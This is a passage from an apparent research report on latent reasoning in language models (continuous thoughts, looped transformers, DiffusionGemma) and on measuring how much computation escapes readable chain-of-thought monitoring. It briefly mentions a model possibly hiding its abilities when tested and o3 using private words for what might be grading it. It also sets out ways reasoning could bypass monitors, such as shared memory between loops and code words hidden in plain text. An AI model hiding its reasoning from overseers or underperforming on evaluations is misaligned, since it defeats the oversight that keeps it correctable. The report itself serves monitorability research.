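Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model does two tasks. In the teacher task, it learns to write out the solution and then the answer. In the student task, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The quantity to minimize is

loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × distance

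The teacher and student losses are ordinary penalties for predicting the wrong text. The distance term compares the teacher's and student's hidden states at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", and trains the student's to match the teacher's, not the reverse. By then the teacher has processed the whole written solution, so if the student's hidden states match in every layer, its continuous thoughts must have supplied similar information.

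Removing the distance term reduced accuracy the most, from 43.7 to 24.5 per cent for GPT-2 on the arithmetic problems. Shen and colleagues also left the last written step out of the teacher's text. When they included it, accuracy was 31.7 per cent, probably because the teacher could copy the answer from that step and its hidden state no longer reflected the rest of the reasoning. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small network before feeding it back in, which adds about one percentage point to accuracy.

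*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Coconut became unstable when given more thoughts, which should have let it solve harder problems. Coconut replaces three written steps by default. When it replaced five, its accuracy dropped to 12.5 per cent, below that of a model with no reasoning. The vectors had become nearly identical, and they mostly encoded numbers and little about whether to add or multiply them.

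SIM-CoT prevents this by adding a decoder during training. The decoder is a second language model that receives one latent vector, zₖ, and has to write out the k-th step of the solution:

loss = λ₁ × Σ −log P(step k | zₖ) + λ₂ × answer loss

In the grass problem, the first vector now has to hold enough information for the decoder to write "4 − 2 = 2". Coconut didn't specify what the vector had to hold. After training, the developer can either discard the decoder, so the model runs as fast as before, or keep it to produce a readable version of each vector.

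### How close does this come to written reasoning?

Wei and colleagues compared the methods on the same arithmetic problems, using GPT-2 and three of Meta's Llama models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Base model | No reasoning | Coconut | CODI | Best result with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 36.6 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 33.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
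| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | not tested | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | not tested | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Continuous thoughts slightly outperform written steps on GPT-2 but trail them by about 8 or 9 points on the two largest models. Hao and colleagues also saw little gain on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, where Coconut scored 43.6 per cent, against 42.2 for answering directly. They suspect that a lot of pretraining on language makes it harder to switch a model to vectors. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, though, the 8-billion-parameter model did better with SIM-CoT than with written steps, averaging 65.2 per cent against 62.6.

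The written reasoning in these comparisons is also very short. The training solutions are bare equations, and the models write about 27 tokens per problem. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens as it tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. Matching the short solutions is little evidence that vectors could replace this longer reasoning. All three methods also learn from written solutions, so the results show that vectors can replace reasoning someone has already written down, but not that a model can discover new reasoning using vectors.

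Experiments of this kind have so far used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### Repeating layers before each token

Researchers have trained looped transformers on far more text. The model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, call Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, and they trained it from scratch on about 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the bottom (P), four in the middle (R) and two at the top (C), and it repeats only the middle four:

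e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ)

The bottom layers turn the text x into vectors e. The middle layers then update a state s over r passes, using e as input each time so that s continues to depend on the text. The top layers turn the final state into a prediction. Because s starts as noise, the model has to learn updates that settle on a good state from any starting point, which lets a user run more passes to get a better answer.

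Geiping and colleagues drew a random number of loops for each training step, averaging 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, they computed gradients through only the last eight loops. Their first two large runs failed. In one, repeated mixing made the hidden states of all the tokens in a text nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops worked no better than one. They solved both problems by changing how they normalized the vectors and lowering the learning rate.

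The finished model solved none of a set of school arithmetic problems with one loop and 42 per cent with 32 loops. It wrote out its steps in both cases, so the loops improved its written reasoning rather than replacing it. Comparing one loop with 32 exaggerates the benefit, because the model rarely stopped after one loop in training. For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin model without looping. After training on 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 10.2 per cent and its twin 2.2 per cent, but the looped model also did many times more computation per token.

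Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, repeats its entire stack of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight loops but cut the number to four when the loss spiked, probably because small disturbances grew as gradients passed through so many loops.

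A small extra network, the exit gate, lets Ouro use fewer than four loops on easy tokens. After loop t, the gate outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. The overall chance of stopping at loop t is λₜ multiplied by the chance of not having stopped earlier. If λ₁ is 0.3 and λ₂ is 0.5, the chance of stopping is 0.3 at loop 1 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 at loop 2. The total is 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.6 on this total, the model would write its token after loop 2.

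Left alone, the gate would learn to use every loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so the gate favours them, and they then get more of the training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a term that rewards spreading the probability over different loops:

loss = Σ pₜ × (prediction loss after loop t) − β × entropy(p)

Here pₜ is the chance of stopping at loop t, and entropy is highest when stopping is equally likely at every loop. Afterwards they train the gate separately to continue only where another loop noticeably improves the prediction.

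Ouro performs well for its size. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 82.4 per cent on competition-style mathematics problems, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters, scored 59.6. Zhu and colleagues then made reasoning versions of both sizes of Ouro by training them on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code. These versions both loop and write a chain of thought. On the 2024 problems from a demanding mathematics contest, the larger one scored 64.7 per cent, between Qwen3-4B at 61.3 and Qwen3-8B at 73.0.

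Loopie, the largest of the three designs, has versions with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (0.6 billion and 2 billion respectively). In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which the layers repeat. With three layers and two loops, Ouro would run layers 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, while Loopie would run 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. In a test on the smaller model, Loopie's order did slightly worse than Ouro's at first, but better after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

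| Model | Parameters | Layers it repeats | Loops in training | Loops in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 of 8 | random, averaging 32 | adjustable |
| Ouro | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | all 24 or all 48 | 8, then 4 | up to 4 |
| Loopie | 6 and 20 billion | all (27 in the larger model) | 2 | 2 |

The number of loops has fallen from about 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie. Ouro uses fewer loops than Huginn despite being smaller, so the drop doesn't show that larger models need fewer loops. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because one loop of Ouro covers many more layers than one of Huginn. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) multiplies layers by loops. By that measure, the larger Ouro model is deeper than Huginn at 32 loops, and only Loopie is much shallower.

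### Does looping justify its cost?

The computation needed for training explains the low loop counts better than model size does. Gao and colleagues point out that running a model N times during training takes roughly N times as much computation. A looped model should therefore be compared with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, not one with the same number of parameters. By this standard, they say, the larger Ouro should be compared with a model of about 10.4 billion parameters and Huginn with one of 112 billion.

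The Huginn figure is too high because only about 1.5 billion of its parameters are in the loop. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model, but it only roughly matched the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OLMo was trained on three times as much text, and Huginn came from a single full run on an untested mix of data, so the design can probably do better than these results.

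Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to improve a model through looping without increasing its training time. They started from an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, cut it to 24 and ran each layer twice. The amount of arithmetic stayed the same, but training needed less memory, so each chip could process more examples at once and ran more efficiently. They used the time saved to make the model wider and add three layers. They report that the resulting model clearly outperforms the original for the same training time.

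They matched the two models by time on the same hardware, though, and they estimate that Loopie does about 42 per cent more arithmetic per token. The comparison is useful to a developer who pays for hardware by the hour, but it is weaker evidence that looping makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) found less benefit from looping. On mathematics and reading comprehension, its looped model scored within about a point of an ordinary model with 2.7 times as many parameters when both used the same amount of computation per answer. But the larger model never scored lower, did better on general knowledge, and took less computation to train. Having fewer parameters is useful on a phone, but training computation matters more to a company building a frontier model.

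### A hidden channel alongside the text

Looping lets a model take more sequential steps before each token, but the number of steps is still limited. The result of Ouro's fourth loop at one position can reach the first loop at the next position only through the token the model writes. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that looped transformers in general can track a changing situation for longer than ordinary ones, but not indefinitely. Tracking it indefinitely requires each state to depend directly on the state before it.

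*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design with this kind of connection. The model still writes a token at each position, but it also passes on the hidden state behind it:

next input = a combination of e(x) and hₜ

Two tests checked whether information travels this way. In one, a counter either reaches its target or doesn't, and the updates after that change nothing. In the other, the model has to recover an initial yes-or-no value after a series of irrelevant operations. Every text ends in the same colon, so the colon itself carries no information about the answer. The tests used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to predict the answer from the input to the first layer. With ordinary input, the probe did little better than guessing, but with the added hidden state it was right 99.6 per cent of the time on the counter and 100 per cent on the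 yes-or-no value.

The top layer had already computed the answer at the previous position, so passing its state down unsurprisingly made the answer available. The tests don't show how much a large model would use this channel for real reasoning. If a large model did, the reader would see unbroken text while unreadable reasoning could run alongside it from the first token to the last, whereas Coconut's unreadable stretch has a clear beginning and end.

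An existing looped model can also gain a connection like this without more training. Geiping and colleagues started Huginn's loops for each token from the previous token's final state instead of random noise. The model still worked, and it needed one or two fewer loops.

### Why developers might make the switch

Latent reasoning could carry more information per step than written reasoning. As section 1 explained, a hidden state can hold around a thousand times as many bits as a token. Hao and colleagues add that most tokens in written reasoning only keep the sentences fluent. But a model may not use all of this capacity. When Shen and colleagues translated CODI's thoughts into tokens, they mostly found the intermediate results that a written solution would have contained. They then trained GPT-2 to write only those results, with and without the operators, and it scored 34 to 36 per cent,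 compared with CODI's 43.7 per cent. So CODI's thoughts carried something more than these results, at least for a small model doing arithmetic.

Speed is a more practical attraction. CODI took 0.06 seconds per problem on GPT-2, compared with 0.17 for written equations and 0.36 for solutions in full sentences. Savings like that would be worth a lot to a company whose models write long chains of thought for millions of users. A looped model, however, would save time only if it could write much less. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra loop is another full pass that must wait for the previous one, and that the memory for earlier tokens grows with the number of loops unless the loops share it.

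Geiping and colleagues' method needs no worked examples of reasoning. They suggest that latent reasoning might capture things that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking or physical intuition. They give this as a motivation, but their benchmarks don't test it.

### What stands in the way

The main obstacle for continuous thoughts is slow training. When a model learns from a written solution, every token is already known, so the model can process all the positions in one pass. But it can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it. Coconut needs seven sequential passes to train on six thoughts, and would need 1,001 to train on a thousand. Looped transformers avoid this problem because each loop can process all the positions at once. This helps explain why researchers could train Ouro on trillions of tokens, while the continuous methods adapt existing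 models using short arithmetic solutions and logic puzzles.

Continuous thoughts also fit poorly with reinforcement learning, which gives current reasoning models much of their ability. The method in section 2 works only if a model's attempts at the same question differ. Written reasoning varies because the model draws each token at random, but CODI produces the same thoughts every time it is given the same question. Shen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest ways to add randomness, but they haven't tried them.

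Looped models still choose tokens at random, so they don't have this problem. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro and saw no significant gain, but the reasons seem specific to their setup. Standard software for fast text generation is built for models in which every token takes the same path through the layers, which isn't true of a model that can stop early. Training ran normally when they fixed the number of loops at four. They suspect that small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

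Instability looks like a smaller barrier. It affected Coconut, Huginn and Ouro, but in each case researchers got a stable model by changing the training or using fewer loops. Nobody has shown that these fixes work at the scale of a frontier model.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep reasoning readable. They can monitor it and use it to find out why a model failed, and DeepSeek gave up a little performance to keep its model's reasoning in one language. Written reasoning can also be used to train other models. Zhu and colleagues could train Ouro on public collections of written solutions, but they couldn't have used another model's hidden states this way, because each model encodes information differently. These benefits might not outweigh a large gain in performance, but continuous thoughts don't yet offer one. The same benefits give developers little reason to avoid looping,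 since a looped model still produces text that looks like ordinary reasoning.

For these reasons, looping seems the more likely change in the near future. A company could also try it on a model it already has. *Closing the Loop* converted an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Repeating the model's layers alone didn't help, but looping worked after further training with a new loss and one added number, which controls how much of the original input each loop receives. The converted model outperformed the original on most benchmarks, even when the original received the same extra training. Moving to continuous thoughts would require a form of reinforcement learning that works on vectors.

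## Can both kinds of loss be measured on one scale?

The best candidate for a common scale is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through anything people can read. Each unreadable step lengthens that chain by the same amount, whether the step is text or a hidden state. But measuring the depth requires deciding which steps are readable, which is much harder for drifted text than for a new architecture.

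### Counting the steps in a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't obvious what counts as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple one.

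Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of only 2, because you can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, so adding 1,152 numbers has a depth of 11.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

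| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The 9 is an upper bound, because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. A network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and isn't vastly larger than the network. Without that size limit, any model would count as shallow, because a giant table could list every possible input and its output. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so researchers find one circuit that works and report its depth.

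Opaque serial depth adapts circuit depth by measuring the longest path between points in the computation that someone has marked as interpretable. The prompt and the final answer always count as interpretable. If every reasoning token does too, the longest such path in an ordinary transformer is a single forward pass.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. The other four attend to the whole text, and each adds 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Converting a token into a vector at the bottom of the stack and a vector into token probabilities at the top adds another 48. The total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for the larger Gemma 3 models:

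| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Many of the extra parameters make the layers wider, and depth grows only with the logarithm of width. Text length has even less effect, since doubling it adds just 20 to the bound for the 27B model.

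Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those worked out by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, and they assumed a much shorter text for the mixture-of-experts model, so part of the gap comes from those differences.

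### How other architectures compare

For other designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive how the bound grows with the number of layers L, the vector width D and the number of tokens T. The notation O(…) omits constant factors. The last column also omits logarithms and gives the number of steps for 62 layers and 1,000 tokens or thoughts.

| Design | Growth of the bound | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | O(L × (log T + log D)) | 62 |
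| Recurrent network | O((L + T) × log D) | 1,062 |
| Continuous chain of thought, if unreadable | O(L × T × (log T + log D)) | 62,000 |

The recurrent network in this comparison replaces attention with recurrent layers, each of which passes a state from one token to the same layer at the next. A path through it can move up a layer or along to the next token, but never back down, so it has at most L + T steps. A continuous chain of thought returns to the bottom of the stack after every thought and can go through all the layers again. In the formula for that design, the first T counts only the thoughts. A model that stores vectors in a lasting memory and later reads and rewrites them has no bound in these terms.

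Looping a whole transformer k times multiplies its depth by k, so a 32-layer model looped twice is about as deep as a 64-layer model run once. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* endorses the argument that the looped model is no harder to monitor than the 64-layer one.

A fixed number of loops normally limits the depth, but the way a model reuses memory can remove that limit. In most looped models, each loop reads only the values that the same loop stored for earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues also describe a way to save memory in which later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong user MBaert works through an example with ten loops and room to store values from five. Loop 6 overwrites the values from loop 1, so loop 1 at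 the next token can read what loop 6 computed at the current one. A chain of computation can then run from token to token without passing through the text, however few loops each token gets. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth would grow with the number of tokens in such a design. A company that reports only the number of loops per token would not reveal whether its model shares memory this way.

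### A thousand unreadable steps

Suppose Gemma 3 27B writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. If people can read all of them, the upper bound on its opaque serial depth is about 11,700. If training has made them all unreadable, they no longer divide the computation into shorter opaque stretches, and the bound rises to about 1,000 × 11,700, or 11.7 million. The bound would be the same if the model used 1,000 unreadable latent thoughts instead. These calculated bounds don't measure ability, and a model might do very little with the extra steps.

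The unreadable tokens don't have to be consecutive to form a chain. Attention lets each forward pass use all the earlier tokens, so a chain can run from one unreadable token to the next and skip the readable ones between them. A thousand code words scattered among 10,000 words of plain English allow as long a chain as a thousand in a row.

Depth also doesn't measure how much information each step can pass on. A model that reasons in garbled tokens can pass on much less per step than one that reasons in hidden states, even though both get the same score.

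### Deciding what counts as readable

This calculation treats each token as either readable or unreadable, but drift is a matter of degree. When o3 wrote "aggregator" to mean something that might be grading it, a reader could still follow the rest of the sentence. Classifying such a token as readable rather than unreadable can change the bound by a factor of a thousand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from the text alone, as Guan and colleagues do in their monitorability tests. No such test has an agreed pass mark. The other is to judge from the model's training whether the natural-language prior from section 1 still outweighs the pressure towards other goals.

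A paraphrasing test can help when the training history doesn't settle whether a model's reasoning text carries a private meaning. Researchers reword the reasoning without changing its ordinary meaning and check whether the model still performs as well. If the model was relying on a private meaning, the rewording should remove it and lower performance. Unfamiliar wording alone can also lower performance, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to earlier work that first fine-tuned the model lightly on both the original and reworded text. The test is harder to apply to hidden states because researchers would need a way to turn the reworded text back into a vector.

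Latent reasoning isn't necessarily unreadable either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether continuous thoughts should count as readable, because some may translate well into tokens, as CODI's mostly did.

### A version that leaves out drift

Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, replace these judgements with a fixed rule. Their measure, NLS depth, is the length of the longest path between "natural-language-rooted" points, which have to meet these conditions:

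- The model starts from pretraining on material people can understand, such as text, code or images. The output of other models that meet the conditions also counts, even if it is garbled.
- Nobody expands what the model can output at that point. Nearly every token must have got its meaning from pretraining, or have a meaning that people gave it, such as a marker for the end of a text. This rules out hidden states and invented tokens.
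- Nobody modifies the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Otherwise, a company could train a model to convert its hidden states into long passages of English and back again, and call the result written reasoning.

They note that these conditions rule out training that sends gradients back through the tokens, as Coconut's training does through its continuous thoughts. Such gradients adjust each thought in whatever way helps the next pass, with nothing to keep it close to human language. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, mostly chooses among texts the model already had some tendency to write.

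The two groups also count gates differently. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which lets them merge several operations into one. They put Gemma 3 1B at no more than 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. For ordinary transformers they give an approximate formula, in which d is the width, S is the length of the text, and the logarithms are rounded up:

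NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

For Gemma 3 27B at its maximum length, this comes to 62 × (52 + 17 + 17), or about 5,300. The rules for readability make a far larger difference than the rules for gates:

| What Gemma 3 27B produces before its answer | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of plain English | 11,700 | 5,300 |
| 1,000 tokens garbled by reinforcement learning | 11.7 million, if judged unreadable | 5,300 |
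| 1,000 mixtures of tokens | 11,700 | 5.3 million |
| 1,000 hidden states | 11.7 million, if judged unreadable | 5.3 million |

In the third row, the model feeds back a probability-weighted average of the vectors of several likely tokens instead of choosing one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues count them as unreadable because the model's pretraining didn't include such averages. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that uses hidden vectors to refine a whole passage at once, also has a high NLS depth.

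Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave out garbled text. They want a number that a company can calculate from the design, the training plan and the intended use before training, while it can still choose a different design. Nobody can predict how far a model's language will drift during reinforcement learning. A rule that reasoning must stay legible would also encourage companies to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful. They also suspect that garbled text will be easier to fix if the architecture still forces long reasoning through tokens.

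The drawback is that NLS depth can't detect drift. If reinforcement learning turned a model's English into the scrambled vocabulary of section 2, the model's NLS depth wouldn't change. But deliberately training a model to use the same vocabulary would probably break the rule against treating tokens as another kind of data, so two models could write the same text and get very different scores.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure can put both kinds of loss on one scale, but only after someone has judged how readable the text is. Sheffield and colleagues avoid that judgement by measuring only one kind of loss. They recommend using NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. Using both seems sensible, because a company can control its model's architecture in advance but can only detect drift by reading what the trained model writes.

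### What a reported depth is worth

Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would make opaque serial depth a baseline for what companies disclose, so the measure's practical faults matter. The bound on the same model's depth can be 4,490 or 1,954, depending on who calculates it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both. OpenAI gave a multiple when it compared Astra with GPT-4, but GPT-4's design is also secret.

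Depth also counts every step equally, however little work the step does. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalises small tables of 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each time adds a depth of about 100, for a total of about 12,200. The operation uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting high score a flaw in their definition.

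Errors of this size are small compared with the effect of switching to continuous thoughts. None of the open-weight reasoning models in their survey has an NLS depth above 17,000. Among these models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years. Looping a model twice would double its depth at once, and a thousand latent steps would equal ten doublings.

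### How much of the depth do models use?

The number of reasoning steps a model can take may grow much faster than its number of layers, because a layer can join two partial chains of reasoning. For one symbolic task, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the most steps that L layers can take in one forward pass between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. If the vectors are wide enough, that maximum is 3 to 4 steps for three layers and 127 to 1,093 for eight. A trained three-layer model reached the predicted maximum.

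But a model may not learn to use the layers during training. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with a puzzle in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model is given the connections and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch without writing anything else. To do better than guessing, it has to trace the branch within a single forward pass. Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of one length and rewarded only the final answer.

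A small transformer with eight layers learned to trace up to three steps, and giving it more layers didn't help. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to trace five. GPT-5.4, which outsiders can't fine-tune, traced seven after seeing a few examples. These figures are generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path, the models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

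Models seem to be limited mostly by whether they can discover a method. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to trace at least 15 steps when their training mixed easy and hard puzzles. So a developer could make a model considerably better at reasoning without writing out steps by changing its training data, without changing its depth.

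Models may also leave part of their depth unused. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that deeper models mostly spread the same kind of computation over more layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to the Qwen2.5 models. They located the layer where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. That layer was about the same fraction of the way through small and large models. It came no later on contest mathematics than on easy language questions, or in versions trained to write long reasoning. This suggests that reasoning training improves how models use their text, not how much computation they do in each forward pass.

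The exact fraction is uncertain. One of Hu and colleagues' measures puts the change at layers 43 to 46 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, while two others put it at layers 57 to 61. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

Direct measurements of unwritten ability can overstate it, because a model can look as if it reasoned in several steps when it only recalled a familiar association between the question and the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts.

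MBaert ran into the same problem in an informal test. Models had to follow a long list of small calculations, such as "b = b - d", and reply with only the final value. GPT-6 Astra could handle lists about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, although OpenAI says their depths are within a factor of two of each other. MBaert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step. On new versions of the test with fewer shortcuts, all the models did worse, but Astra still outperformed the others by about a factor of three. The test can't show whether Astra has more depth than OpenAI's statement suggests or uses its depth better.

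*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) takes a broader approach and estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that frontier models can complete without written reasoning. This is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but Sheffield and colleagues doubt that anyone can standardise it yet. A model told to answer immediately may not try hard, or may hide what it can do. Heavy fine-tuning would draw out more of its ability, but could also teach it new skills.

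## Are the two a continuum or different in kind?

Drift and latent reasoning are not two ends of a single scale. Several ways of reasoning fall between plain English and a continuous chain of thought without clearly belonging to either route. Readability varies by degree across these cases, but some other properties that matter to a monitor change abruptly, and not all at the same point.

### The cases in between

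In the glove order from section 1, supplier A costs 453 and supplier B costs 459. A model under pressure to be brief might write "A 408+45=453, B 459, so A". This is *terse but readable text*, and anyone can check it. After more training, the model might start using "overshadow" to mean "reject" and write "A 453 B 459 overshadow B". That would be *private shorthand*, like o3's use of "watchers". A reader who has seen enough examples can work it out.

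*Filler tokens* have no content. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models with rows of dots, numbers or letters between each question and its answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally. To test whether DeepSeek V3 was working on the problem at those positions, Brauer and colleagues took the values it had stored there for one problem and copied them into a similar one. This changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases, though the model gave the first problem's answer in only 6 per cent.

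Filler gives a model room for parallel work but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps (section 2). In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in a single forward pass, but spread over more positions. Filler therefore allows hidden work without adding opaque serial depth.

*Abstract chain of thought* uses tokens that have no meaning until training gives them one. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 such tokens to small open models. In the first training exercise, the model gets a question, a written solution, abstract tokens and the answer. When predicting the answer, it can use the question and the abstract tokens but not the written solution, so any information from the solution has to pass through the abstract tokens. In the second exercise, the model produces abstract tokens from the question alone.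 After three rounds of both exercises, reinforcement learning favours the abstract sequences that lead to good answers.

With this training, Qwen3-8B solved 90.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, using an average of 144 tokens, including the response. A version trained to reason in English solved 92.6 per cent with 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the abstract tokens reduced accuracy to about 83 per cent, roughly where the model had started, so their order matters. On harder problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, the abstract version nearly matched the English one (24.4 against 25.6 per cent) and used 3,438 tokens instead of 9,343. But Ramji and colleagues capped the abstract part at 128 tokens, so more than 3,300 of those tokens must have been ordinary text in the response, where the model probably did much of its reasoning.

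*Blended embeddings* are the mixtures of tokens from section 4. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) defines the basic version, called Soft Thinking. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "A" plus 0.3 times the vector for "B". In principle this keeps both options open. *Text diffusion* applies the same kind of blend to a whole passage at once. *Continuous thoughts* skip the vocabulary and pass on the hidden state itself. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) falls between blends and continuous thoughts. It combines the hidden state with the model's token probabilities because those probabilities help keep the reasoning organised.

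### DiffusionGemma, readable or not

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, is the best test of where these cases belong, because Google measured it under both assumptions. The model writes in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases. Each canvas starts as random tokens, and the model revises all 256 positions together, up to 48 times. Each position can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones.

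At each position, the model passes a token and a blended vector from one revision to the next. It keeps the token if it is confident in it and otherwise replaces it with a random one. Nobody can read the blended vector directly. Once a canvas is finished, the model treats it as ordinary text and starts the next one.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds on its opaque serial depth:

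| Model | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the comparable ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut that figure to about a third.

To find out which row applies, Engels and colleagues first removed most of the information from the blended vectors. In one version, they kept only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. In another, they kept only the eight most likely tokens. Neither change lowered performance on programming, contest mathematics or graduate-level science questions. So, on average, the model doesn't need anything in those vectors beyond a short list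 of likely words.

A list of words can still be a code, so Engels and colleagues also generated responses to 800 real user prompts and compared each listed token with the finished text. They counted a token as understood if it matched the final token at its position or within ten positions of it, or was close in meaning to one of these. With the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent of tokens counted as understood even at the first revision. With the top eight tokens, many didn't, especially in later revisions, when the model was nearly certain of one token and the other seven were mostly noise. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out opaque reasoning in that noise.

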